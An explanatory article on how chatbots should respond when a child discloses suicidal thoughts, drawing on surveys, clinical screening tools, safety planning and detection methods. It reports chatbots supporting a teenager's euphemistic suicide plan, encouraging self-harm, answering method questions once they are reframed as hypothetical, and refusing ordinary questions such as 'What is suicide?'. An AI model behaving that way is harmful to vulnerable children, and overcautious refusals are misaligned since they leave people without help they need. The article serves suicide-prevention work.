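# How chatbots should respond when a child expresses suicidal thoughts

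## Why do children tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The chatbots widely used today run on large language models, which produce a plausible reply to almost anything users type. Children use them for schoolwork and entertainment, and a growing number talk to them about their feelings. Some of those conversations turn to suicide. The subject became widely known through the deaths of Sewell Setzer, 14, in 2024 and Adam Raine, 16, in 2025, who had both discussed suicide with a chatbot.

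In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures, along with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Any popular chatbot will therefore have suicidal children among its users, whatever its makers designed it for.

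### Terms and products

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, which can be passive (a wish to be dead) or active (thoughts of killing oneself). It becomes suicidal planning when the person chooses a method or a time, or starts making preparations. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. A disclosure is a message in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts, directly or by hinting. A child is anyone under 18.

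*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes these states as a range, from self-injury with no wish to die, through passive and active ideation, to planning, intent, preparation and attempt. People do not move through it one step at a time, and a person can approach a crisis and come back from it within one conversation. Self-injury differs from a suicide attempt in its purpose, but past self-injury and past attempts are the most reliable signs of later risk.

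Children mainly use two kinds of chatbot. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle any task. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer an ongoing relationship or role-play, with the chatbot writing as a character that the user has picked or made up. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) used this division when testing how popular chatbots handle adolescent health crises. The division matters for suicide because companies design companion apps for engagement and emotional connection, and that aim can conflict with the limits that a crisis calls for (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*).

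A teenager can also use a general assistant as a companion, by asking it to play a boyfriend or talking to it every night as a friend. Age rules do not reliably keep children out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over, but at first relies on them to affirm their age when they open an account, according to its *Protecting well-being of users*. The company then looks for signs in conversation that a user is younger, and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

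### How many young people confide in chatbots?

The most careful survey on the question is by McBain and colleagues. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 members of a nationally representative US panel, aged 12 to 21, to fill in an online questionnaire, and 1,009 did. They named examples of chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and asked respondents whether they had ever used one. They then asked those who had whether they had sought mental health advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting to match the US population, 19.2% of all respondents had sought such advice, or an estimated 8.2 million young people.

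That sample includes adults, who use chatbots this way more than children do. The rate was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21. Of the 677 respondents under 18 in the analysis, 106 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 16% before weighting. The question also does not mention suicide, so those who answered yes could include children who wanted to calm down before an exam as well as children who wanted to die.

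Use seems to be growing quickly. The same team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found a share of 13.1% in February and March 2025. The rise came within about eight months, although slight changes in the wording of the questions may account for some of it.

Of the survey respondents who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages are based on only 184 people, so the first has a sampling error of roughly seven points either way, and more after weighting. They also cover only whether users told anyone about the chatbot. A girl may hide that from her mother and still talk to her about feeling low. In fact, respondents who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health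 were more likely than others to have used a chatbot for it, and 27.7% of them had.

Other surveys give larger numbers, mostly because they ask about something broader. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* reports that 29% of more than 1,000 US minors aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot for guidance or information on sensitive or personal matters. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for "companionship", which includes emotional support and much else. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such figures may measure different things, since each uses its own definition.

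### What teenagers report about harm

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about their use of chatbots and their bad experiences with them. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot. Of those users, 85% said they did so for entertainment and 49.2% for emotional or mental health support, so about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed had gone to a chatbot for support.

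Hinduja and Patchin asked respondents about 13 kinds of harmful experience, and 47.1% reported at least one. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% of these respondents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds reported such experiences more often than older teenagers.

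These numbers are alarming but hard to interpret, because accounts of the survey differ on whom the percentages describe. Florida Atlantic University applies the 47.1% to "the teens surveyed", while Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, applies it only to chatbot users. If 14.7% of users were encouraged to self-harm, that is about 9% of all teenagers. If the 14.7% refers to all teenagers, it is about 24% of users. Gallagher also writes of exposure to messages promoting self-harm or suicide, which is a weaker claim than saying the respondents were personally encouraged to self-harm.

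Self-reports can show that many teenagers remember an exchange as harmful, but not what the chatbot wrote, whether the teenager had asked for it as part of a horror story, or whether the exchange left anyone more suicidal. Careless answers also inflate figures for uncommon events. Boys in this survey were more likely than girls to report using chatbots for emotional support, whereas McBain and colleagues found that girls and young women had about twice the odds of seeking mental health advice from one. Both samples are meant to be nationally representative, so readers should be cautious about the details.

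### What the companies can count

A company that runs a chatbot can examine the conversations themselves instead of relying on users' memories. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week.

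To get the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and used an automated system to flag matches in real traffic. Because the rate is so low, small errors can distort it. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless user in every thousand, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.10%, two-thirds of the published 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimate also misses users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, because it counts only explicit signs.

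The estimate covers users of every age, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for children. A year later, in October 2026, the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The Thai news site PostToday (2026) cited newer OpenAI figures showing that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch, but these measure only time spent. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide risk, but its description of the system doesn't include a rate. The 0.15% figure therefore remains useful as an order of magnitude, but it is weak evidence about children in particular.

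### Why a chatbot first?

McBain and colleagues did not ask respondents why they chose a chatbot over a person, so any explanation is partly inference. The simplest is that a chatbot is available at any hour. UMass Chan Medical School gives the hypothetical example of a girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend and opens an app because she does not want to wake her parents. Professional help is much harder to get at any time of day, and about four in ten US teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services.

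A child who is already using a chatbot for homework can mention suicidal thoughts between two other questions, without first deciding to look for help.

Children may also turn to chatbots because they fear being judged. Zuromski and colleagues note that adolescents are unusually sensitive to what others think of them, and telling a friend about suicidal thoughts means facing that friend at school the next day. A chatbot replies at once, usually in a warm tone, and Nagata and colleagues argue that the absence of social risk may make it especially appealing to young people with depression or anxiety. It also doesn't normally alert parents, which matters a lot to a child who fears they will find out. Saltz and Leibowicz say only that chatbots "seemingly" offer privacy without judgment, and the company may still scan or keep what the child writes.

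The limited evidence available suggests that children bring existing distress to chatbots, rather than that chatbots cause it. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. The wish to escape and the wish for company explained part of the link. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) found that vulnerable children, including those with special educational needs or a health condition needing professional help, were especially likely to treat chatbots as companions. Neither finding rules out harm to a particular child once the conversation has begun.

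### How teenagers disclose

Few children disclose suicidal thoughts as explicitly as someone testing a chatbot would. According to Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the helpline Crisis Text Line, adolescents typically talk about suicide indirectly and ambiguously, in a relaxed tone, and reveal information gradually. Slang makes disclosures even harder to recognise. Many teenagers write "unalive" for "kill", and "kms", short for "kill myself", may express real intent or irritation at a maths test. Disclosing suicidal thoughts as a joke lets a child see how the listener reacts and take it back if the reaction is bad.

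Some hints contain no word for death. Saltz and Leibowicz give two themes from a leading theory of suicide: feeling like a burden on others and feeling that one belongs nowhere. A teenager who writes that her family would have less to worry about without her is hinting at the first. Other hints use a euphemism that makes sense only within a story. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wished to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the wish.

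A child may also hint at suicidal thoughts in messages sent days apart. On Monday, a boy might ask for help with an essay and add that the grade won't matter. On Wednesday he mentions that he has stopped sleeping, and on Friday he asks for help wording a letter to his little brother, "for later". Each message is unremarkable on its own, so a chatbot that doesn't consider the earlier ones has no reason to change how it responds.

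It is unclear how closely such examples match real life. Zuromski and colleagues found that the existing evaluations had used simulated teenagers rather than real conversations between distressed children and chatbots. Their description of how adolescents communicate is still a better starting point than a test made up of plain statements.

### Notice, respond, connect

When a child discloses suicidal thoughts, a chatbot must first recognise the danger, which with teenagers means noticing hints across a whole conversation. It must then respond warmly, without agreeing that death is a solution or shutting the conversation down at the mention of suicide.

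The chatbot must also connect the child with a parent if that is safe, another trusted adult, or a trained crisis worker. Zuromski and colleagues consider a phone number the bare minimum because it leaves the next step to the child. Many young people have told no one that they talk to a chatbot about their mental health, so the adults around them may not know to ask. A chatbot cannot sit with a child through the night or make the home safer, so someone who can needs to know about the child's suicidal thoughts.

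## What should a chatbot say to a child who mentions suicide?

Doctors, nurses and school counsellors regularly talk with children about suicide, and many follow a short script. These scripts weren't written for chatbots, but they show what a trained adult asks, in what order, and how they act on the answers.

### The questions clinicians ask

Many US emergency departments use the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), published by the US National Institute of Mental Health. The ASQ's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* starts with four yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead. The third is whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week, and the fourth is whether they have ever tried to kill themselves. If the patient answers yes to any of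 these, staff ask, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" If the answer is yes, staff keep the patient in sight until someone has done a full evaluation. If it is no, the patient usually needs a longer conversation but not constant watching.

When a young patient refuses to answer a suicide screening question, staff treat the refusal as a positive result, which they don't do with adults. A chatbot could do the same when a teenager changes the subject, since the teenager hasn't denied having suicidal thoughts.

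Researchers chose the four questions by testing 17 candidates on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 and comparing the answers with a longer questionnaire. *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (2012) reports that the best four identified 96.9% of the patients at elevated risk and wrongly flagged about one in eight of the others. Only 14 of the 344 patients who came in for medical or surgical reasons were at elevated risk. If the false-alarm rate was the same in that group, about three in four of its positive results were wrong. A yes is therefore a reason to keep talking, but it is rarely enough on its own to justify calling an ambulance.

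The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale measures suicidal thoughts in more detail. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* lists its five levels of severity as a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. The shortest versions involve two to six questions, depending on the answers, according to the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian. The Columbia Lighthouse Project says in its *FAQ* that users, who include teachers, relatives and high school students, need no mental health training. Lacking a clinical licence is therefore no reason for a chatbot not to ask. But unlike a teacher, a chatbot can't walk a child who answers yes to the counsellor's office.

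### Does asking put the idea in a child's head?

Many adults avoid the word "suicide" with children because they fear it will give them the idea. *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (Gould et al., 2005) tested that fear with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of two mental health surveys. 1,172 students got a survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and 1,170 got the same survey without those questions. Two days later, all the students filled in a second survey that asked about suicide.

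The two groups had nearly the same results. Right after the first survey, distress averaged 5.5 among students who had seen the suicide questions and 5.1 among those who had not, on a scale from −12 to 60. In the second survey, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported suicidal thoughts. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, but the trial doesn't rule out a real effect. A rough calculation from these figures gives a range from about one percentage point fewer students with suicidal thoughts to about two and a half points more.

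High-risk students did no worse when asked about suicide. Depressed students who had seen the suicide questions were less distressed than depressed students who had not, and previous attempters who had seen them were less suicidal than those who had not. Gould told Psychiatric News that being asked may have been a relief, since students are often afraid to raise the subject themselves. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project, a review of all 13 papers published between 2001 and 2014 on whether asking about suicide increases suicidal thoughts found no statistically significant increase in any of them.

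However, Gould and colleagues tested a classroom survey, not a chatbot talking to a distressed child who is alone. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how talking to chatbots affected their suicide risk. A question that does no harm also may not help. An overview of systematic reviews, *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, concluded that the benefits and harms of screening young people for suicide risk are still unknown. But the fear of planting the idea is a poor reason for a chatbot to avoid asking about suicide.

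### What goes into the reply

Clinicians begin by acknowledging that the child has spoken up. In NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment*, a guide to the longer conversation that follows a positive screen, the clinician thanks the patient and says that these things are hard to talk about. A chatbot can do this easily. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr et al., 2025) looked at how 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots responded to the same two scripted scenarios, and found that the chatbots reassured the client more often than the therapists did.

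The harder part is to take the child's pain seriously without endorsing the conclusion the child draws from it. If a boy writes that his family would be happier without him, "that makes sense" is a dangerous reply, even if kindly meant. Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians as accepting that the patient feels like a burden while offering to look together at whether it is true. Chatbots may be poor at telling acceptance of a feeling from agreement with the belief behind it. In research that Zuromski and colleagues review, chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal statements and gave warm-sounding ones higher marks than suicide experts did, even where the experts found the reply clinically inappropriate.

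The chatbot should then ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" This is better than "Are you safe?", because a child can say yes and mean only that they are safe from outside danger. It is also better than "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?", because a teenager may say yes and mean only non-suicidal self-injury. The NIMH guide has separate questions about hurting oneself and killing oneself.

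If the answer is yes, clinicians ask how often the thoughts come, when they last came and whether the patient is having them now. They also ask whether the patient has a plan and the means to carry it out. A detailed plan worries them more than a vague one, and a plan the patient could carry out with something at home worries them even more.

Guidance conflicts on how far these questions should go. NIMH tells clinicians to ask patients who have no plan how they would kill themselves if they were going to. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) advises against that hypothetical question when the young person denies current suicidal thoughts. This advice suits a chatbot better. A chatbot needs to know whether the child has a plan and whether what they would use is within reach, because both affect what it should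 write next. It doesn't need the child to work out a method, and it shouldn't ask for details.

Making the surroundings safer means making anything the child might use harder to reach, which may give a suicidal crisis time to pass. This is mostly for an adult to do, by locking dangerous items away or taking them out of the house. Hiding them may not be enough. In one study that Foster and colleagues cite, some caregivers thought their child didn't know where one such item was kept, but 40% of those children said they did. A chatbot can ask a child to leave the room and go where other people are. It shouldn't ask the child to collect the items, since that would put them in the child's hands.

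#### The safety plan

Clinicians often write these arrangements down as a safety plan, a short list that the patient can follow in the next crisis. The usual form is by Stanley and Brown (2021), in *Stanley-Brown Safety Plan*, and has six steps:

1. the warning signs that a crisis is coming;
2. things the person can do alone to take their mind off it, such as drawing or walking the dog;
3. people and places that offer distraction;
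4. people to ask for help;
5. professionals and services to contact;
6. ways to make the surroundings safer.

The order matters because the early steps require less of the person. At step three, a girl can text a friend about a film without saying that she is in crisis. She doesn't have to tell anyone until step four.

Adults who received safety planning had a 43% lower rate of suicide attempts and deaths, according to Foster and colleagues. The evidence for children is much weaker. In *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found ten studies with 1,002 participants aged 10 to 19, and could combine results from five. Safety planning as the main treatment was not associated with fewer suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were small and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they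 may have missed a real benefit. Only two of the ten included children under 12.

A chatbot could help a calm teenager draft the six steps of a safety plan, and the draft may be useful. But several steps depend on other people, and a plan that nobody else has seen lacks much of what may make it work. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, a study of adolescents in outpatient emergency care, found that parents' view of the safety plan was associated with a fall in their child's self-injury, though not in suicidal thoughts. Foster and colleagues advise introducing the plan when the patient is calm and able to focus, so a chatbot shouldn't start one with a child who may act within the hour.

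#### Finding an adult, naming a crisis line and staying

NIMH tells clinicians to ask whether there is a trusted adult the patient can talk to, and who it is. Asking for a name is more useful than advising a child to "reach out to someone you trust", because it prompts the child to choose a particular person. Young people are often more comfortable talking to an adult who isn't their parent, and for some a parent is part of the danger, so a chatbot shouldn't assume that the child will choose a parent. Once the child has named someone, the chatbot can help them write the first text message to that person.

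The reply should then name a crisis line that works where the child lives and explain in a few words what it is. In the US that is 988, which takes calls and texts at any hour. A chatbot has to get such details from a list that someone keeps up to date. The Stanley and Brown form, for example, still has the older ten-digit number. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, telling someone to call 988 is not in itself a safety plan.

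After giving the number, the chatbot should stay in the conversation. A hospital doesn't leave a patient alone while they are having suicidal thoughts, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may do harm because it amounts to abandoning the user. When they compared company policies in February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI described empathy and calming exercises alongside a referral. But a child who feels better after an hour with a chatbot may put off telling anyone, so the chatbot should keep bringing up the person the child has named and asking whether that person has answered.

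A chatbot shouldn't ask the child to promise not to attempt suicide. Clinicians once had patients make this promise in written "no-suicide contracts". *Safety Planning*, a review of care for patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, and warns that patients who sign one may hide their suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A child who is fond of a companion chatbot could easily hide them from it for the same reason.

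### Should a chatbot assess risk at all?

There is little dispute that most of these steps also suit a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues see general agreement emerging that a reply should contain empathy, validation, and resources and referrals. The disagreement is over the questions about plan, means and intent, which clinicians ask to judge how much danger a patient is in.

The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues wanted chatbots to ask about suicide risk. They said that in a crisis they themselves become blunt and directive, and ask whether the client has a plan and the means to carry it out. The chatbots gave plenty of firm advice about an ordinary family conflict but became tentative when the client turned suicidal. The models date from May 2024 and the newest ones may behave differently, but the therapists' point applies to any model, because a chatbot that hasn't asked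 whether a child intends to act tonight has no basis for choosing between suggesting a counsellor's appointment and an emergency call.

Critics of risk assessment reply that even experts can't do it well. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The ASQ is less accurate at predicting suicidal behaviour than at detecting current suicidal thoughts. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* cites two studies in which it identified 77% and 67% of the young people who later returned to hospital for a suicide-related reason. Recent clinical guidelines recommend against using such measures to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people, according to *Using a Safety Planning Mobile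 App to Address Suicidality in Young People*.

A chatbot has less information than a clinician. It can't see that a girl has been crying, and it usually doesn't know whether she has attempted suicide before. It also can't arrange the care that follows an assessment. Under NIMH's guide, the clinician finishes by sending the patient to an emergency department, referring them for an appointment, preferably within 72 hours, or deciding that less is needed. If possible, a nurse phones within 48 hours. Unless its makers have built a warm handoff, which connects the child directly to a human helper, a chatbot can only urge the child to find someone who will do these things.

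Those who want a chatbot only to support and refer sometimes compare it to a "gatekeeper", an ordinary person briefly trained in a method called Question, Persuade, Refer. Saltz and Leibowicz give "do you have a plan?" as an example of what gatekeepers ask. So both sides can accept some questions, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should go on to decide that a child is at low risk.

In NIMH's guide, the clinician ends the assessment by asking whether the patient needs help to stay safe. A yes is a reason to act immediately, but a no does not show that the patient is safe. This suggests that a child's answers can make a chatbot's reply more urgent, but that the chatbot should not drop the subject, whatever the child says.

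### When the child asks for dangerous information

A child may disclose suicidal thoughts and, sometimes in the same message, ask for something that could help them die, such as details of a method, ways to hide the signs from parents, or a farewell note. The chatbot must refuse the request, and should do so in one sentence without lecturing, so that the rest of the reply can be about the child.

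Saltz and Leibowicz print sample chatbot replies to a request of this kind. The first is a single-sentence refusal with a web link. Another recognises that the user is in pain, lists several crisis lines and suggests people to talk to. Both withhold the information, but a child who gets the first learns only that the subject is forbidden. A better reply would also ask whether the child is thinking of suicide, because the request is a warning sign.

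A chatbot has to keep refusing when the child gives a new reason for asking. In one test that Zuromski and colleagues describe, researchers wrote that they were at high risk and then recast their questions as hypothetical or academic, and many models answered despite the earlier statement. If a boy says that he wants to die and an hour later makes a request "for a school presentation", the chatbot should still treat him as suicidal.

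Refusing too many questions about suicide is also a mistake. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots would not answer "What is suicide?". A child may ask this because a classmate has died or because she is afraid for her sister. Chatbots can safely explain what suicide is, how to help a friend and what happens when someone contacts a crisis line. If the child seems upset, the chatbot can answer and then ask how she is doing.

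### Matching the reply to the danger

A chatbot shouldn't treat every disclosure as an emergency. The Columbia Lighthouse Project tells users of its scale not to handle low or moderate risk like high risk, and in its experience only 1% to 2% of the people screened need more acute care. If a boy admits that he sometimes wishes he didn't exist and the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance, he may never mention it again. The table adapts the clinical rules to what a chatbot can do.

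| What the child discloses | What to ask | What to urge |
|---|---|---|
| A passive wish to be dead | Whether there are also thoughts of suicide, and whether they are there now | Tell a named adult today; see a doctor or counsellor soon; contact a crisis line at any hour if it gets worse |
| Active thoughts and a plan | Whether the child might act now, whether the means are within reach, and who is nearby | Go to an adult now and stay with them; move away from the means; call or text a crisis line now, or emergency services if the child might act or no adult is there |
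| An attempt in progress, or one just made | Only whether anyone is with the child | Call emergency services at once; shout for or fetch the nearest person |

Replies should get shorter as the danger rises. One of the therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues wanted the emergency number in the first sentence, because someone under that much stress won't read a long text. Over the two scenarios, the chatbots wrote about 1,400 words on average and the therapists about 390. During an attempt, the chatbot should not ask about feelings or reasons. It should keep urging the child to get emergency help even if the child says they feel fine now or have changed their mind. A chatbot that cannot send help should say so plainly and should not ask for an address, because the child may then wait for an ambulance that nobody has called.

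A child's age affects how the chatbot should word its questions and how much it can leave the child to do. The standard Columbia questions have worked with children as young as 6, so a 10-year-old can usually understand a plain question about killing oneself. If the child doesn't understand, the chatbot can use the version for the youngest children, which asks whether they have thought about how to make themselves "not alive anymore". A 10-year-old needs short sentences, one question at a time and a single task, which is to get a grown-up now. There is so little research on safety plans for children under 12 that a chatbot has no basis for making one with a 10-year-old without an adult.

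A 17-year-old can do more than a younger child. He may recognise his own warning signs and be willing to text a crisis line himself, and he will probably want a say in which adult finds out. But he is still a child, and under NIMH's guide the clinician routinely interviews patient and parent together, needing the patient's permission only from the age of 18. Letting a 17-year-old choose which adult to tell respects his independence, as long as the chatbot doesn't offer telling nobody as an option. If the chatbot doesn't know the user's age, it should write for a younger child, since an older teenager loses little by getting a simple message.

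### A worked example

In this fictional example, a 14-year-old girl has been revising biology with a general-purpose assistant. At 10 p.m. she writes: "my mom has enough to deal with without me. kinda wish i could just not wake up tmrw lol. anyway can u quiz me on cells".

A poor reply would be: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way, but I can't discuss this topic. If you are in crisis, please call 988. Now, cells! What does the nucleus do?" The number is correct, and a test that checked only for a helpline referral would pass this reply. But the girl has just hinted that she feels like a burden, and the chatbot refuses to talk about it. It doesn't ask what she meant, so it can't know whether she is having a bad evening or planning suicide. "If you are in crisis" leaves her to decide whether she is, and the cheerful return to biology treats her "lol" as a sign that she was joking.

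A good reply needs only a few more lines:

| Line of the reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Thanks for telling me that. The quiz can wait a minute." | It thanks her, as a clinician would, and doesn't let the joke or the change of subject end the matter. |
| "It sounds like you're worn out, and worried that you're making things harder for your mom." | It shows that the chatbot took in what she wrote. "Worried that" leaves open whether it is true. |
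| "When you say you wish you wouldn't wake up, are you thinking about killing yourself?" | She has expressed a passive wish. The plain question finds out whether there is more, and she can answer it in one word. |
| "Is any of this on your mind right now, or have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight?" | Her answer decides how urgent the next message must be. It doesn't ask about methods. |
| "Which adult could you tell tonight? It could be your mom, or an aunt or a coach. I can help you write the text." | It asks for a particular person, doesn't assume that her mother is the right one, and makes the first step smaller. |
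| "You can also call or text 988 any time and talk to a trained person. If you might act on this, or you've already hurt yourself, call 911 and get someone in the room with you now." | She gets the emergency instruction before she has answered, in case she never does. Each number comes with its purpose. |
| "I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or send anyone. I'll keep answering while you reach someone." | It is honest about what the chatbot can't do, and it keeps the conversation open. |

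The chatbot's next step depends on her answer. Suppose she writes, "no not like that, im just so tired of everything". The chatbot can believe her without treating the matter as settled. It can ask what has made things so hard lately, help her write to her aunt, and then give her the quiz if she still wants it. After the quiz, it should ask whether her aunt has replied.

If she writes instead that she has been thinking about how to do it and has what she needs in her room, the next message should be much shorter: "Please leave your room now and go to your mom, even if you have to wake her. Tell her you're thinking about killing yourself and need her to stay with you. If you can't get to her right away, call 911. Is she home?"

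## How can a chatbot recognise that a child is at risk?

In the biology example, a good reply depends on recognising that "kinda wish i could just not wake up tmrw lol" matters more than the quiz. The language model that writes the reply can recognise this from the conversation. Separate software can also monitor what users type and intervene, for example by displaying a crisis line. OpenAI moves sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models it describes as safer.

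Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on real-time detection in the chatbots that the public uses. The evidence comes mostly from companies' own accounts and from simulated conversations.

### Keyword filters

The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases, such as "suicide" and "kill myself". When a message contains one of them, the software gives a fixed response, usually contact details for a crisis line. A keyword filter is fast, inexpensive to run and predictable. A child who types "I want to kill myself" will trigger it every time, whatever the language model would have written.

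A keyword filter would miss the girl's message, which contains nothing that would be on its list. Adding "wake up" would also flag teenagers complaining about early lessons. "Unalive" is easy to add, but slang changes. A filter would also flag an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Even so, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that many chatbots in use rely heavily on keyword rules and stock crisis messages. A filter is a reasonable backstop for explicit statements, but teenagers often don't say explicitly that they are suicidal.

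### Classifiers for single messages

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. People label many messages as showing suicide risk or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match their labels. It then scores each new message, and the company decides how high the score must be before the service reacts. A lower threshold catches more children in danger but also flags more who are not. It therefore raises sensitivity, the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and lowers specificity, the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag.

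Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, uses two classifiers. The first converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words. Ash's makers tuned this classifier to miss as few signs of risk as possible. The second, a slower language model, checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

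Stamatis and colleagues checked this system on 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model reviewed them all and marked 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifiers had already flagged 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. The clinicians did not check the 456, but if all of them were genuine, the classifiers found about 85% of the known cases.

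In 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifiers missed, the model writing the replies had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved only non-suicidal self-injury. This supports using the two kinds of detection together, though four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The count also leaves out any conversation that both the classifiers and the rereading model missed.

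One user in the audit explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. The user later wrote only in this code. Because these messages contained no statement about suicide, the classifiers did not flag them. The model writing the replies recognised the code from the explanation earlier in the conversation and gave crisis resources.

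### Reading the whole conversation

A large language model normally works from the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so it can connect a hint with something the child wrote twenty minutes earlier. It can also consider where the conversation is heading. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* contrasts two conversations. In the first, a person describes self-harm but gradually begins to name other ways to cope. In the second, a person's small talk drifts towards detailed questions about methods. A detector that checks each message separately may flag the first conversation, which is going well, and pass every message in the second.

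A model may not use the context it has. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as a depressed 15-year-old girl in conversations with ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. The girl had stopped her medication, left school and cut off her friends and family. She wished to join her AI friends "in eternity" and planned to do so within days.

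All ten chatbots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide, but three, including both companion apps, supported the girl's plan when she described it with a euphemism. Clark thought it unclear whether these three understood the euphemism. They had been told that she was depressed and isolated but did not connect this with her plan. Nine of the ten also supported her wish to stay in her room for a month without speaking to any human, although withdrawal from other people is a warning sign.

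Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position, which makes agreement more likely. Newer models may also do better. The test covered only ten chatbots, chosen for convenience, so its result of three in ten can't be used to estimate how often chatbots in general would make this mistake. It does show that a chatbot can pass a check that uses explicit statements and still support a suicidal plan.

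#### Do models get worse as conversations lengthen?

Teenagers may talk to a chatbot for hours, while most tests last a few messages. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversation length affects the detection of suicidal thoughts. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different points in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, up to 200 speaker turns in. They then asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to classify the statements.

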